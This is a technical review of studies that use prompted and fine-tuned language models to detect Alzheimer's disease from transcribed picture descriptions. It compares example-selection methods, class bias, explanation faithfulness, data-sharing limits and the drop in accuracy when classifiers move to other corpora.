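> Text: "The mother is drying a plate and the sink is running over." Condition → HEALTHY CONTROL
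>
> Text: "There's a boy, and he's, uh, getting something up there." Condition → ALZHEIMER'S DISEASE
>
> Text: (the new transcript) Condition →

The model continues the text after the last arrow, and a program reads the label from the continuation. Some prompts are much longer. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Delta-KNN*, listed 14 things to look for in the picture and told the model to comment on vocabulary, sentence structure, content, coherence and fluency before answering.

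LLMs learn well from a few examples when the words of a text clearly indicate its label. For example, a review that calls a film dull is probably negative. Picture descriptions show AD less directly, through what speakers leave out, repeat or describe vaguely. The two examples in the prompt above differ in length, in the objects they mention and in one "uh", and the prompt doesn't indicate which of these differences matters.

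If the examples show no clear pattern, the model may copy one of their labels or give the answer it tends to give anyway. Li and colleagues found that models were usually less accurate with one example than with none, probably because a single example shows only one of the two labels.

### Favouring one class

When prompted without examples, many models give almost everyone the same label. Taherinezhad and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini (2024) the recordings and transcripts of the 71 ADReSSo test speakers. Its F1 was 0.70 for impaired speakers and 0.29 for healthy ones, which is only possible if it flagged all 35 patients and 30 of the 36 controls. Always answering "AD" would give an F1 of 0.66 for impaired speakers, so the model barely improved on that. Qwen 2.5 Omni (2025) had the opposite bias, flagging only 15 of the 35 patients and 6 of the controls.

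Without examples, the same model can label too many people as patients in one study and too few in another. In Li and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B identified all 24 patients in the ADReSS test set but classified fewer than 4 of the 24 controls as healthy on average. When Su and colleagues (2025) ran that model without examples on the same 48 people, it identified only 5 of the patients and classified 20 controls as healthy. The wording of the prompts may explain the difference. Li and colleagues' prompt tells the model to consider grammar and fluency, and ordinary speech always has flaws in both.

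Showing the model examples from both classes partly corrects the bias. With two random examples of each class, specificity in Li and colleagues' test rose from 15% to 58%, while sensitivity fell only from 100% to 93%.

### Results by model

The first table shows accuracy on the 48 ADReSS test speakers, where guessing gives 50%. "Delta-KNN" is a method for choosing examples, and "MMSE-based" examples include a probability derived from the speaker's score on the MMSE, a 30-point cognitive test.

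| Model and year | No examples | With examples | Examples in the prompt | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B v0.2 (2023) | 65% | 82% | 28, MMSE-based | *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 (2024) | 67.7% | 76.0% | 4, Delta-KNN | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 57.6% | 80.5% | 4, Delta-KNN | Li and colleagues |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 57.7% | 70.0% | 8, random | Su and colleagues (2026) |
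| Qwen2.5 7B (2024) | 66.8% | 67.7% | 4, Delta-KNN | Li and colleagues |
| Qwen3 8B (2025) | – | 76% | 22, MMSE-based | *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection* |

Taherinezhad and colleagues tested nine models on transcripts from the 71 ADReSSo test speakers. They tried 2 to 12 examples and chose the number using the validation speakers.

| Model and year | F1, no examples | Best F1 with examples | Best way of choosing them |
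|---|---|---|---|
| MedAlpaca 7B (2023) | – | 0.67 | Random |
| Llama 3.2 3B (2024) | 0.73 | 0.73 | Typical of their class |
| Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 0.55 | 0.72 | Nearest to the new transcript |
| Ministral 8B (2024) | 0.57 | 0.73 | Typical of their class |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | – | 0.79 | Typical of their class |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | – | 0.80 | Nearest to the new transcript |
| GPT-4o (2024) | – | 0.81 | Typical of their class |
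| Gemini 2.0 Flash (2024) | – | 0.81 | Nearest to the new transcript |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | – | 0.79 | Typical of their class |

The paper's abstract gives 0.65 for Llama 8B without examples, but the gains reported in its results section fit 0.55.

Larger models did better when prompted, although size made no difference when the same team fine-tuned its models. The five largest models scored between 0.79 and 0.81, and the smaller ones scored 0.73 or less. For GPT-4o, prompting with a good set of examples worked about as well as fine-tuning, which gave 0.79. Llama 3.2 3B did much better with fine-tuning than with prompting, scoring 0.83.

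The newest models that classified transcripts in these studies are DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 8B, both from 2025. GPT-5 only wrote explanations for another model's prompt. None of the studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their scores describe older and mostly small models. Testing a current model on transcripts from the same 48 or 71 people would be quick, and it is worth doing before building a new classifier with the more elaborate methods below.

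### Choosing the examples

The usual way to choose examples for a prompt is to pick the training transcripts whose embeddings are nearest to that of the new one. Embeddings mostly capture what a text is about, so a description that mentions the boy, the stool and the jar will have neighbours that mention the same things, whatever the speakers' diagnoses. In Li and colleagues' test, nearest examples gave 70.1% accuracy and random ones 75.7%. Su and colleagues (2026) found almost no difference, with 71.0% for nearest examples and 70.0% for random ones.

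Taherinezhad and colleagues also tried class-typical examples, the transcripts whose embeddings are closest to their class average. This was the best method for five of the nine models. It also gives every new speaker the same prompt, so a clinician can check the examples once. However, the ranking of methods for any single model is uncertain, because a gap of 0.02 in F1 is only one or two people out of 71.

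Delta-KNN measures how much each example actually helps:

1. For every pair of training transcripts i and j, the program has the LLM classify j without examples, then again with i as the only example. The gain is δ(i, j) = P₁ − P₀, where P₀ and P₁ are the probabilities that the LLM gives to j's correct label before and after the program adds i.
2. For a new transcript, the program finds the 13 training transcripts with the nearest embeddings and averages each candidate's gain over those 13. The candidates with the highest averages go into the prompt, two from each class.

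If a candidate raises the probability of the correct label from 0.4 to 0.7 for one neighbour and lowers it from 0.6 to 0.5 for another, its average gain over the two is 0.1. The 108 ADReSS training transcripts form 11,556 ordered pairs, and Li and colleagues ran each pair several times to average out random variation. The method doesn't change the model's weights, but it uses every label in the training set, much as training a classifier does.

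Delta-KNN raised Llama 3.1 8B to 80.5% on ADReSS, five points above its score with random examples. The AUC rose from 0.815 to 0.858. The balance of errors changed more, with sensitivity falling from 93% to 71% and specificity rising from 58% to 86%. A clinic that wants to miss few patients might prefer random examples or a lower threshold.

Li and colleagues also tested Delta-KNN on Canary, a Canadian dataset of 63 memory-clinic patients and 67 healthy people. It reached 78.5%, compared with 73.1% for randomly chosen examples and 71.7% for fine-tuned BERT. The 78.5% may be somewhat high, because Canary's patients are about ten years older than its controls and the researchers chose the number of neighbours by cross-validation on the same 130 people.

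The number and order of the examples matter too. Delta-KNN did best with four. With 80, all the selection methods scored about 72% on the ADReSS test speakers, which was eight points lower than with four for Delta-KNN and two points higher for nearest examples. Taherinezhad and colleagues' larger models stopped improving after about six examples, but Mistral 7B did best with 28. When Li and colleagues tried all 24 possible orders of four random examples, accuracy ranged from 69% to 81%, a difference of six people. With Delta-KNN's examples, it ranged from 76% to 83%.

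### Anchoring examples to cognitive-test scores

A plain label hides how ill a person is. In *MMSE-Calibrated Few-Shot Prompting for Alzheimer's Detection*, each example therefore carries a probability of AD calculated from the speaker's MMSE score m. For patients the formula is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(30 − m)/T)),

and for controls it is the same expression minus 0.5, with a different T. The researchers fixed the two values of T by deciding that a patient who scores 26 should get 0.60 and a control who scores 26 should get 0.40. That makes T about 9.9 for patients and 1.8 for controls. A patient with a score of 17 then gets 0.79, a control with 29 gets 0.13, and a control with 28 gets 0.25. The prompt never includes the new speaker's MMSE score.

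With 14 examples per class that included probabilities, Mistral 7B reached 82% accuracy and an AUC of 0.86. With the same number of examples but no probabilities, its accuracy was 76%, a difference of about three of the 48 test speakers. The comparison is also tilted towards the new method, because the researchers tried every number of examples from 0 to 20 per class on the test speakers and compared the two versions at 14, where the new method did best.

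The researchers chose the formula for the probabilities in the examples without fitting it to data on how often people with a given score have AD. The model's own probabilities may therefore be poorly calibrated, even though they rank people well by AUC.

### Adding written reasoning

Other remedies are to have the model reason in writing before it answers, or to show it examples with explanations. Taherinezhad and colleagues had larger models write an explanation for each example. Llama 3.1 8B improved from an F1 of 0.72 to 0.76 or 0.78 (the paper gives both figures). Ministral 8B went from 0.73 to 0.72 and Llama 3.2 3B from 0.73 to 0.66, even with the explanations that worked best for each model, although all three models had improved on the validation speakers.

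Another prompt used a "tree of thought" without examples, in which the model writes short comments as three imagined experts and then chooses a label. When the prompt named the experts' fields, such as speech-language pathology, the F1 of Llama 8B rose from 0.55 to 0.71 and that of Ministral from 0.57 to 0.69, but that of Llama 3B fell from 0.73 to 0.68. Always answering "AD" gives 0.66 on this test set, so even the improved scores are modest.

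Li and colleagues found that the effect of the prompt depends on the model. With Delta-KNN examples, Llama was most accurate on ADReSS, at 83.6%, when prompted to reason step by step. Qwen2.5 was most accurate, at 78.1%, when it answered directly from a short prompt. Its accuracy fell to 64.6% when the prompt added a description of the task and a request for reasoning.

Examples also teach the model the form of the answer. Mistral often left out its comment when the examples had none, even though the instructions required one. The MMSE study solved this by adding comments written by GPT-5 to the examples. The best accuracy was again 82%, with 19 examples per class.

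### Label words and EK-ICL

The words a prompt uses for the two classes can change the model's answers. Of the 30 pairs Su and colleagues (2025) compared, "Good" and "Bad" worked best, while "AD" and "Non-AD", an obvious choice, gave inconsistent results. Other pairs that contained "Bad", such as "Bad" and "Healthy", were also fairly stable. The researchers suggest that "good" and "bad" appear as labels far more often than clinical terms in an LLM's training data. However, "Good" and "Bad" made little difference in ordinary prompting with random or nearest examples.

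They helped only within a larger method called EK-ICL (explicit knowledge in-context learners), which adds information from a small BERT-based model trained on the 108 ADReSS training transcripts. The small model supplies a confidence score between 0 and 1 and a weight for each word. The program adds up these weights for six kinds of word (subjects, objects, actions, locations, fillers and pronouns) to make a second score, and uses the same categories to find training transcripts with a similar pattern. The final label is a vote over the answers to three prompts, each with one example.

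Su and colleagues (2025) removed one part at a time and measured accuracy:

| Version | ADReSS test | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full EK-ICL | 93.75% | 88.1% | 80.5% |
| Without the small model's confidence score | 50.0% | 38.1% | 44.3% |
| Without the word-category score | 87.5% | 76.2% | 71.8% |
| Without the search for similar patterns | 83.3% | 83.3% | 71.2% |

Without the confidence score, the LLM labelled almost everyone healthy. Going by the reported percentages, it flagged as having AD none of the 48 ADReSS speakers, 1 of the 42 Lu speakers and 4 of the 549 Pitt transcripts. So there is no sign that the LLM could detect AD from the transcript and the example alone. Most of the information probably came from the small model.

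The paper doesn't report the small model's accuracy on its own, so it is unclear how much the LLM adds. The closest substitute is SPZ, the BERT trained on perturbed transcripts, which uses no LLM. SPZ correctly classified one fewer ADReSS speaker than EK-ICL, two fewer Lu speakers and 14 fewer of the 549 Pitt transcripts, although the Pitt set probably includes the training transcripts. If SPZ is a fair stand-in, the LLM and the components around it add two to five percentage points of accuracy.

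In the other rows of the table, accuracy also falls when the confidence score stays and another part of the prompt is removed. This could mean that the LLM contributes more by combining several kinds of evidence, or that an incomplete prompt makes it depart from a correct score. An earlier method that gave the LLM a small model's scores but used ordinary label words found only 1 of the 24 patients when the prompt had no examples, so the LLM doesn't reliably follow the score.

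A simple experiment would show whether EK-ICL does better than the small model alone. Su and colleagues could label each transcript using only the small model's score, count the people for whom EK-ICL gives a different answer, and see which answer is right more often. Without that result, EK-ICL's 93.75% is poor evidence that prompted LLMs can detect AD.

### DA4ICL: varied examples and injected vectors

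Su and colleagues (2026) dropped the small model and changed both the examples and the LLM's internal numbers. Their method, DA4ICL, first retrieves eight examples for each new transcript. From each class, AD and control, it takes the transcripts most and least similar in meaning and those closest and furthest in length. The contrast is meant to show the LLM more of the range within each class.

The second step uses the arrow that precedes each example's label. As an LLM reads a prompt, it computes a vector for every token at each of its layers, 32 in Llama 3.1 8B. The vector at the arrow sums up what the model has read so far. For each of the eight examples, the program retrieves eight further examples by the same criteria, puts them in front of it, runs the model and saves the vector v at its arrow. It then uses v to change the vector h at the same arrow in the real prompt:

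h′ = h × (1 + γ × (v · h) / |h|²).

Here v is rescaled to the typical length for its layer, and γ is 1 in the first eight and last eight layers and 0.2 in the sixteen between them. The adjustment changes only the length of h, not its direction, so the eight further examples affect h only through a single number per layer.

The table shows how accuracy changed as the researchers added each part, averaged over ten runs:

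| Prompt | ADReSS test | Lu | Pitt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight random examples | 70.0% | 71.0% | 66.5% |
| Eight varied examples | 77.3% | 77.9% | 75.9% |
| Varied, plus injection from random further examples | 80.6% | 79.1% | 79.0% |
| Varied, plus injection from nearest further examples | 80.4% | 80.0% | 79.2% |
| Varied, plus injection from varied further examples | 85.8% | 81.4% | 79.4% |

Choosing varied examples accounts for most of the gain on Lu and Pitt, and it needs no access to the model's internals. Injection adds three or four points on Pitt, whichever further examples the program uses. Choosing the further examples carefully seems to matter only on the 48 ADReSS speakers, where it makes a difference of about five points.

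The injection may therefore work mainly by lengthening the vectors at the arrows, whatever the further examples contain. Adding the whole vector v, which carries far more information, gave 76.4% on Pitt, about the same as no injection. Multiplying every h by a fixed number and leaving out the further examples could test this explanation. It would also save time, since DA4ICL took 522 seconds in a timing test and plain prompting took 16.

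DA4ICL's remaining errors show the limits of judging by content. The model classified as healthy some patients who mentioned the sink, the stool and the cookie jar in fluent, orderly sentences, despite their fillers and substitutions such as "ladder" for "stool". It labeled some controls who made jokes as "AD".

### Using the LLM to rate descriptions

An LLM can also just rate each description on a few qualities, while a simple classifier learns from the labelled data how to weigh the ratings. This deals with class bias, because a model that rates everyone too harshly may still rate patients more harshly than controls, and the classifier can set its threshold between the two groups' ratings.

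Xu, Kadambi and colleagues (2026), in *AI-based Cognitive-linguistic Features for Dementia Assessment in Picture Description*, had LLMs rate picture descriptions on seven qualities from 0 (normal) to 3 (severe). These include whether the speaker mentions the most important things, makes clear what each pronoun refers to, and says what the people in the picture are thinking. The prompt included five worked examples from an earlier clinical analysis.

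Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) rated how well speakers in the Pitt corpus mentioned the important things, with higher ratings meaning greater impairment. Controls averaged 0.60 and the clinical group 1.57. Llama 3.2 3B's averages were 1.78 and 2.11, so it rated even healthy speakers as moderately impaired. The gap between the groups was 1.15 standard deviations for Claude and 0.35 for Llama. The researchers then trained XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees, on the seven ratings. It classified 41 of the 48 ADReSS test speakers correctly (85%), which is about as accurate as the better prompting methods, and a clinician can check the seven ratings behind each prediction.

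*Advancing Alzheimer Disease Prediction With Large Language Model–Based Linguistic Feature Analysis* (Hsu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores. GPT-4 (2023) rated each ADReSSo transcript from 1 to 7 on readability, fluency, richness of detail and relevant keywords, and explained each rating. The method then turned the transcript and the explanations into embeddings and trained a small neural network on both. Over three runs, the mean accuracy was 91.1% and the mean specificity 96.3%. The paper's "sensitivity" equals its accuracy because it averages over both classes. The sensitivity for patients, calculated from the accuracy and specificity, is 86%, or 30 of the 35 patients.

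The separate parts of the system do much worse than the whole:

| Input to the neural network | Correct out of 71 | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations only | 41 | 0.58 |
| Transcript only | 55 | 0.77 |
| Both | 65 | 0.92 |

The network in the first row, which was given only embeddings of the explanations, was right just 58% of the time, which is surprising. The ratings differ between the groups by about 1.1 to 1.2 standard deviations, so a simple threshold on one rating would be right about 72% of the time. The network evidently did not extract much of the information in the ratings, yet adding the same embeddings to the transcript embeddings produced ten more correct answers.

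Part of that jump may come from chance and from choices based on test results. Hsu and colleagues compared two ways of removing the examiner's words, which gave F1 scores of 0.82 and 0.92. The higher figure matches the final test score, so they may have picked the method by its result on the 71 test speakers. A logistic regression on the four ratings alone, with all choices made on the training speakers, would show more clearly what GPT-4 contributes.

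### Different answers from one run to the next

LLMs usually pick each word at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always choose the likeliest word, but Taherinezhad and colleagues still got slightly different answers when they repeated the same prompt. When they took a majority vote over five runs, F1 on the validation speakers stayed the same for one model and fell by 0.03 for two others.

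Changing the examples adds more variation. Su and colleagues (2026) ran a prompt with eight random examples ten times and found a standard deviation of 4 points in accuracy on ADReSS, or two people. With four random examples, Li and colleagues found a standard deviation of 9 points in specificity over three runs, although the average looked reasonable.

Ratings also vary between visits. Xu and colleagues looked at people who described the picture twice and kept the same diagnosis. For the rating of important content, the intraclass correlation (1 means repeated ratings agree perfectly) was 0.55 for Claude and 0.12 for Llama 3B. Some of this variation is real change in the speaker, but Llama's ratings are too unstable for following a patient over time.

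Studies also need a rule for scoring unreadable answers. The MMSE study describes earlier work in which Mistral gave six answers without a usable label, and the researchers counted all six as healthy. That rule raises specificity if the speakers were healthy and misses patients if they weren't. Reports of prompting results should give the exact model version, the settings, the examples and their order, the number of runs and the number of unreadable answers.

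### Explanations that may not match the decision

Prompted LLMs can explain their answers, and several papers present this as an advantage over BERT. But a plausible explanation may have little to do with what produced the label. In EK-ICL, for example, the answer depends heavily on the small model's score, so an explanation that cites only the speaker's pronouns would leave out the main cause.

Li and colleagues compared Llama's answers with those of a clinician who read the same ten Canary transcripts. Llama got nine right and the clinician eight. The clinician judged one patient with mild AD to be healthy because the patient's clear description of the scene included causes and relationships. Llama labeled this patient correctly, with a probability of 0.7. Its reasons included sentences that begin with "And", which are normal in speech, and the mention of a driveway outside the window,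 which it treated as a mistake. Llama was not shown the picture, and the prompt's list of objects included nothing outside the window.

Expert ratings don't show whether explanations are faithful. In Hsu and colleagues' study, two neurologists preferred the new system's explanations to those of an older method in 89 of 108 comparisons, all involving people whom both systems had classified correctly. Xu and colleagues had eight speech-language pathologists rate Claude's explanations for ten transcripts, and the average agreement was 3.99 out of 5. The raters knew each speaker's diagnosis and MMSE score, which makes a matching explanation look more convincing.

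The explanations in the MMSE study's examples have a similar weakness, because GPT-5 had the diagnosis when it wrote them. Editing the transcript is a better test. If the model's explanation for flagging someone is repeated phrases, researchers can remove the repetitions and see whether the label or the probability changes.

### Sending transcripts to outside services

Models such as GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini run on their owners' computers, so using them means sending each transcript to another company. DementiaBank's terms restrict this. According to Su and colleagues (2026), members may not upload the raw files to external platforms. Several of the studies above nevertheless used commercial models on DementiaBank speech. Before sending any data, researchers should ask TalkBank whether their contract with the provider satisfies the terms.

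Li and colleagues tested only open models, partly for privacy, but they used an outside service, an OpenAI embedding model, to find the nearest transcripts. On the ADReSS training speakers, accuracy was 79.2% with OpenAI's embeddings and 77.3% with Llama's own, so keeping everything local would have lowered accuracy by about two percentage points.

Performance fell more for Hsu and colleagues, whose F1 dropped from 0.91 to 0.82 when they replaced GPT-4 and OpenAI's embeddings with Llama 3 8B and an open embedding model, both running locally. Xu and colleagues could not share their recordings from a Wisconsin research centre, so for those they used a small local Llama model that they fine-tuned to imitate Claude's ratings of the Pitt transcripts.

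## Testing a classifier on speakers from another corpus

When researchers train a classifier on some Pitt speakers and test it on others, both groups talked to the same examiners in the same years and got their diagnoses from the same clinic. Even with a careful split, the score shows only how well the classifier works on 1980s Pittsburgh. An external test shows how well it works elsewhere. The researcher runs the finished classifier, unchanged, on people whom someone else recruited:

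1. Freeze the whole system. This means the weights, the speech recogniser and its version, the text cleaning, the vocabulary, any prompt with its examples, and the threshold that turns a score into a label.
2. Check that no test speaker appears in the training data, which rules out testing an ADReSS model on Pitt.
3. Run the system once on everyone who meets the entry rules, and count the recordings it couldn't process.
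4. Report sensitivity and specificity separately, each with its interval, next to the same two figures for held-out speakers from the original corpus.

Researchers are often tempted to change the threshold. If they set it after seeing the new scores, the result describes a classifier that no clinic could have had in advance. They need to report sensitivity and specificity separately because accuracy depends on the mix of people tested:

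accuracy = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × specificity,

where π is the share of people with AD. The same classifier can therefore have different accuracies in two corpora just because one contains more patients.

### From Pitt to Lu

Madden and colleagues published a test of this kind in June 2026. They first compared six kinds of system on Pitt and dropped any with a sensitivity below 0.75 on the training transcripts. This rule favours systems that memorise those transcripts. A neural network that got every training transcript right passed, although it was only 72% accurate on the test speakers. BioMixtral, prompted with four examples, got 71% on the training transcripts and was dropped. It had not been trained on those transcripts, so its 71% is closer to a test score and about as good as the network's 72%.

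| System | Training accuracy | Development accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts (TF-IDF) | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Word counts plus an embedding | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Neural network on embeddings | 1.00 | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The best system first used a BERT-based program to pick out representative sentences from each transcript and add them to the end of the text, so those sentences counted twice. It then combined 10,000 values based on word counts with an embedding of the text from LaBSE, a sentence-embedding model, and applied regularised logistic regression. Madden and colleagues ran this system on transcripts from the people with AD and the controls in the Lu corpus. The counts below are the whole numbers that best fit their reported figures.

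| | Pitt test set | Lu |
|---|---|---|
| People with AD flagged | 50 of 54 transcripts (93%) | 7 of 16 people (44%) |
| Controls cleared | 39 of 43 transcripts (91%) | 23 of 27 people (85%) |
| Accuracy | 92% | 70% |

Specificity hardly changed, but the classifier missed more than half of the Lu patients. It was right for 30 of the 43 Lu speakers, and labeling every speaker a control would have been right for 27. With equal numbers of patients and controls, the classifier's accuracy would be about 64% on Lu and 92% on Pitt, so the reported fall from 92% to 70% understates the loss.

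The Lu results are also imprecise. The 95% Wilson intervals are 23% to 67% for sensitivity and 68% to 94% for specificity. The AUC was 0.64, with a margin of about 0.18 either way for this number of people, so the classifier might rank them no better than chance. The low AUC also means that a badly placed threshold can't be the whole problem, and that lowering the threshold to find more patients would bring many false alarms.

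Part of the apparent fall from Pitt to Lu comes from an unusually high Pitt test score. The classifier did better on the test speakers than on its own training data, which suggests that they were easy to classify. On the development and test sets combined, it classified about 85% of transcripts correctly and identified 84% of the patients' transcripts. Compared with these combined results, accuracy on Lu is about 15 points lower instead of 22, but sensitivity still falls by nearly half.

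The disagreement about the Lu labels is unlikely to explain the poor result. If Madden and colleagues had swapped the two groups, correcting the labels would lower the AUC to 0.36, worse than guessing. The counts may also be compatible. Sun and colleagues list 27 AD recordings and 29 controls, and they may have counted every kind of dementia as AD, since Madden and colleagues' 16 people with AD and 11 with other diagnoses add up to 27.

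### What changed between the two corpora

The Lu and Pitt corpora differ in average age (79 in Lu, 68 in Pitt) and in who made the diagnoses. The Pitt recordings are from the 1980s, and those in Lu come from other rooms, microphones and examiners. The Pitt patients averaged 17.8 points on the MMSE, while Lu has no recorded MMSE scores.

The classifier missed patients but raised few false alarms, which fits milder illness among the patients better than greater age among the controls. Healthy people of 79 may search for words more than healthy people of 65, so older controls should mainly produce false alarms. Milder illness would make patients harder to detect. But Lu collected many of the recordings in memory-care facilities, whose residents usually have fairly advanced dementia. Without MMSE scores, nobody can check whether these patients were in fact less severely ill.

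A difference in transcription could also explain this result. Madden and colleagues say they transcribed the recordings with Whisper, but their Pitt word lists contain notation such as "xxx" and "runnin g", which suggests that at least some of the training text was transcribed by hand. These fragments are more common in patients' transcripts, as is "laughs", which is probably also a transcriber's note. If the Lu transcripts came from Whisper and lacked these fragments, the classifier would have lost some of its evidence for AD, and the controls' scores would have changed less. This would lower sensitivity and leave specificity nearly unchanged. Comparing the vocabulary of the two sets of transcripts would quickly confirm or rule out this explanation.

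The study can't separate these causes because they all changed at once, and 16 patients are too few to divide by age or severity. Madden and colleagues could partly address this by reporting the classifier's sensitivity for Pitt patients over 75 and for those with high MMSE scores. If it is low in either group, age or severity may explain some of the loss on Lu.

Sun and colleagues isolated the effect of noise removal, using models that classify the sound of speech. They cleaned the raw Pitt recordings with each of five noise-removal programs, trained a model on each version, and tested it on Lu recordings that were either raw or cleaned in the same way. Cleaning both corpora always worked better than cleaning only the training recordings, but never better than leaving both raw. Noise removal therefore seems to damage something useful for transfer, although each comparison rests on the same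 56 Lu recordings.

### From picture descriptions to conversation

The speakers in Lu and Pitt described the same picture, but Jiang and colleagues tested transfer between different kinds of speech, using Pitt, the interviews in CCC and the autobiographical narratives in SLaCAD. They trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small LLM from 2024, on every combination of the three corpora and tested each version on held-out transcripts from all three. The table gives macro-F1, for which random guessing scores about 0.5 when the classes are balanced.

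| Training corpora | Tested on Pitt | Tested on CCC | Tested on SLaCAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| CCC | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| SLaCAD | 0.49 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Pitt and CCC | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Pitt and SLaCAD | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.47 |
| CCC and SLaCAD | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| All three | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.63 |

A result counts as an external test only if the model did not train on the tested corpus. The best score on these tests is 0.57, so no version of the model clearly transferred from one kind of talk to another. The large gains from pooling corpora, such as the rise to 0.84 on CCC, appear only when the model has also trained on labelled transcripts from the tested corpus.

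The model trained on CCC alone also failed on CCC, which weakens the evidence that distribution shift caused the Pitt model's failure there. The CCC model may have had too little training. In the full mixture, Jiang and colleagues repeated the CCC and SLaCAD transcripts until each corpus supplied 1,041 training rows, as many as Pitt. If they did not repeat them in the runs without Pitt, the CCC model trained on only about 84 rows per pass, and the gain from adding Pitt could come partly from longer training.

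Jiang and colleagues' version of Pitt appears to include the tasks that only patients did, so a model trained on it may flag healthy people as patients when they talk about their lives instead of describing a picture. The results on SLaCAD are consistent with this. Nearly all of its speakers are healthy, but the Pitt-only model was right just 57% of the time, so it must have flagged more than a third of the healthy speakers' texts. Training on the Cookie Theft task alone would show how much of the failure comes from the patient-only tasks.

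SLaCAD includes only 9 people with AD, which is too few to measure sensitivity. Jiang and colleagues trained on 80% of each class and tested on the other 20%, leaving about two people with AD in the test set. The scores of their BERT and T5 models are consistent with a test set containing two AD texts, of which BERT detected neither and T5 detected one. Detecting one more would raise T5's sensitivity from 50% to 100%.

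Jiang and colleagues don't describe the CCC split as separated by speaker, and some people in CCC gave several interviews, so the same person may appear in both the training and test sets. The test set has only about 21 transcripts, so a few recognisable speakers could account for much of the pooled model's success.

### Retraining on a second corpus

Some studies call a test external even though the researchers retrained the system on the new corpus. Taherinezhad and colleagues describe their work on the Delaware corpus as external validation, but they fine-tuned GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B on speakers from that corpus. They split its 205 participants, 99 with MCI and 106 controls, into 124 for training, 40 for validation and 41 for testing. They chose the settings on the validation speakers and classified each test speaker by majority vote over the predictions for the different speaking tasks.

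GPT-4o reached an F1 of 0.82 and Llama 0.76. Prompting with labelled examples gave 0.80 and 0.74. Always answering "MCI" would give about 0.66, so the systems did detect some signal. The results suggest that the same method can work on other tasks and milder impairment, given about 160 labelled speakers. They don't show whether the models trained on ADReSSo would work on Delaware speakers. Running those models unchanged on the Delaware Cookie Theft descriptions would test that, though the change from AD to MCI would make the task harder.

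Studies that use a second corpus differ mainly in how much of it the system has seen before the test:

| Design | What the system gets from the new corpus before the test | What the score measures | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| External test | Nothing | Performance on arrival at a new clinic | Madden and colleagues on Lu |
| Adaptation without labels | Recordings or transcripts, no diagnoses | Performance after a clinic has collected speech | Adversarial self-training on Lu |
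| Pooled training | Some labelled speakers, added to the old data | Performance after a clinic has diagnosed some speakers | Jiang and colleagues' mixtures |
| Retraining | All the labelled training speakers | Whether the recipe works again | Taherinezhad and colleagues on Delaware |

All four designs are useful, but a developer who wants to sell one fixed classifier to many clinics needs the external test. A memory clinic that has diagnosed patients for years could reasonably retrain or adapt a model if it sets aside some of its own patients for testing.

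### Adapting with labelled speakers

Pooling and adaptation are meant to keep the benefit of Pitt's several hundred transcripts while fitting the classifier to new speakers. Shahla Farzana and Natalie Parde used hand-designed measures in their 2023 paper on adapting dementia detection to new kinds of speech, then turned to pretrained models in *Domain Adaptation via Prompt Learning for Alzheimer's Detection* (2024). They fine-tuned BERT on two corpora at once and added a sentence to each transcript identifying it as a description of a picture (Cookie Theft) or an interview about health and wellbeing (CCC). Each text also contained a statement about the speaker's diagnosis with a blank for BERT to fill in.

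The added sentence lets the model treat the same words differently in different settings. Vague talk about "things" may be a stronger sign of AD when the speaker is describing a picture than in a conversation about the past. Other methods try to make the two corpora look alike and then apply one rule to both, which fails if the signs of AD differ between them.

Farzana and Parde's best group of three models, trained on CCC and the ADReSS training set together, averaged 90.3% accuracy on the 48 ADReSS test speakers. Fine-tuned BERT usually gets 81% to 83% there without CCC. The gain is three or four people, and some of it may come from selection, because the group consists of the three best-performing templates and Farzana and Parde describe no separate validation set. They mainly compare their models with two methods that train only small sets of prompt vectors, which are weak baselines that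 scored between 54% and 71%. They don't report results for the same BERT and template trained on ADReSS alone, which would show whether the CCC interviews helped.

Training on Pitt and part of CCC gave 85.3% accuracy on the rest of CCC, compared with 66% for always answering "control". The scores of individual templates had standard deviations of about 14 points. Farzana and Parde removed any explicit mention of dementia from the interviews, a useful precaution with free conversation. They don't say whether they kept each CCC speaker within one fold, though the 289 transcripts come from only 82 people.

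Their most useful result for a clinic is that a classifier trained mainly on CCC came close to its accuracy with all 108 labelled ADReSS transcripts when it saw only 16 or 32 from each class. With 2, 4 or 8 from each class, accuracy varied a lot. If this holds elsewhere, a clinic could adapt a classifier with a few dozen diagnosed patients and controls. It would still have to test the classifier on other people, and for the reasons of sample size given earlier, that test group would have to be much larger than the adaptation group.

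### Adapting without diagnoses

Recordings are easier to collect than diagnoses, so some researchers adapt a classifier using only unlabelled speech. *Robust Cross-Domain Speech-Based Alzheimer's Disease Detection via Iterative Adversarial Self-Training* (September 2026) alternates between two methods:

- In domain adversarial training, a second small network tries to tell whether a recording comes from the old corpus or the new one. The program trains the main model to classify AD while making that second network fail, so that features specific to one corpus lose their influence.
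- In self-training, the model labels the new recordings itself. The program adds the most confident of these guesses to the training data as if they were diagnoses, and trains the model again.

The models in this study use sound, not text, and most are built on XLSR, a speech model pretrained on many languages. Without adaptation, all of them lost accuracy on Lu. The worst case was an XLSR model fine-tuned on ADReSS, which fell from 84% to 50%, slightly below the 51% that always answering "AD" would give. With adaptation, the best models reached 87.5%.

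The results with and without adaptation aren't comparable. The percentages without adaptation are consistent with a test set of 74 Lu clips, and those with adaptation with only 16, because the researchers used the other 80% of the clips for adapting. An accuracy of 87.5% is then 14 clips out of 16, with a confidence interval from 64% to 97%. The researchers don't say whether clips from the same person could be in both the adaptation and test sets. Testing the unadapted models on the same 16 clips would make the comparison fair, and repeating the split several times would make better use of the small corpus.

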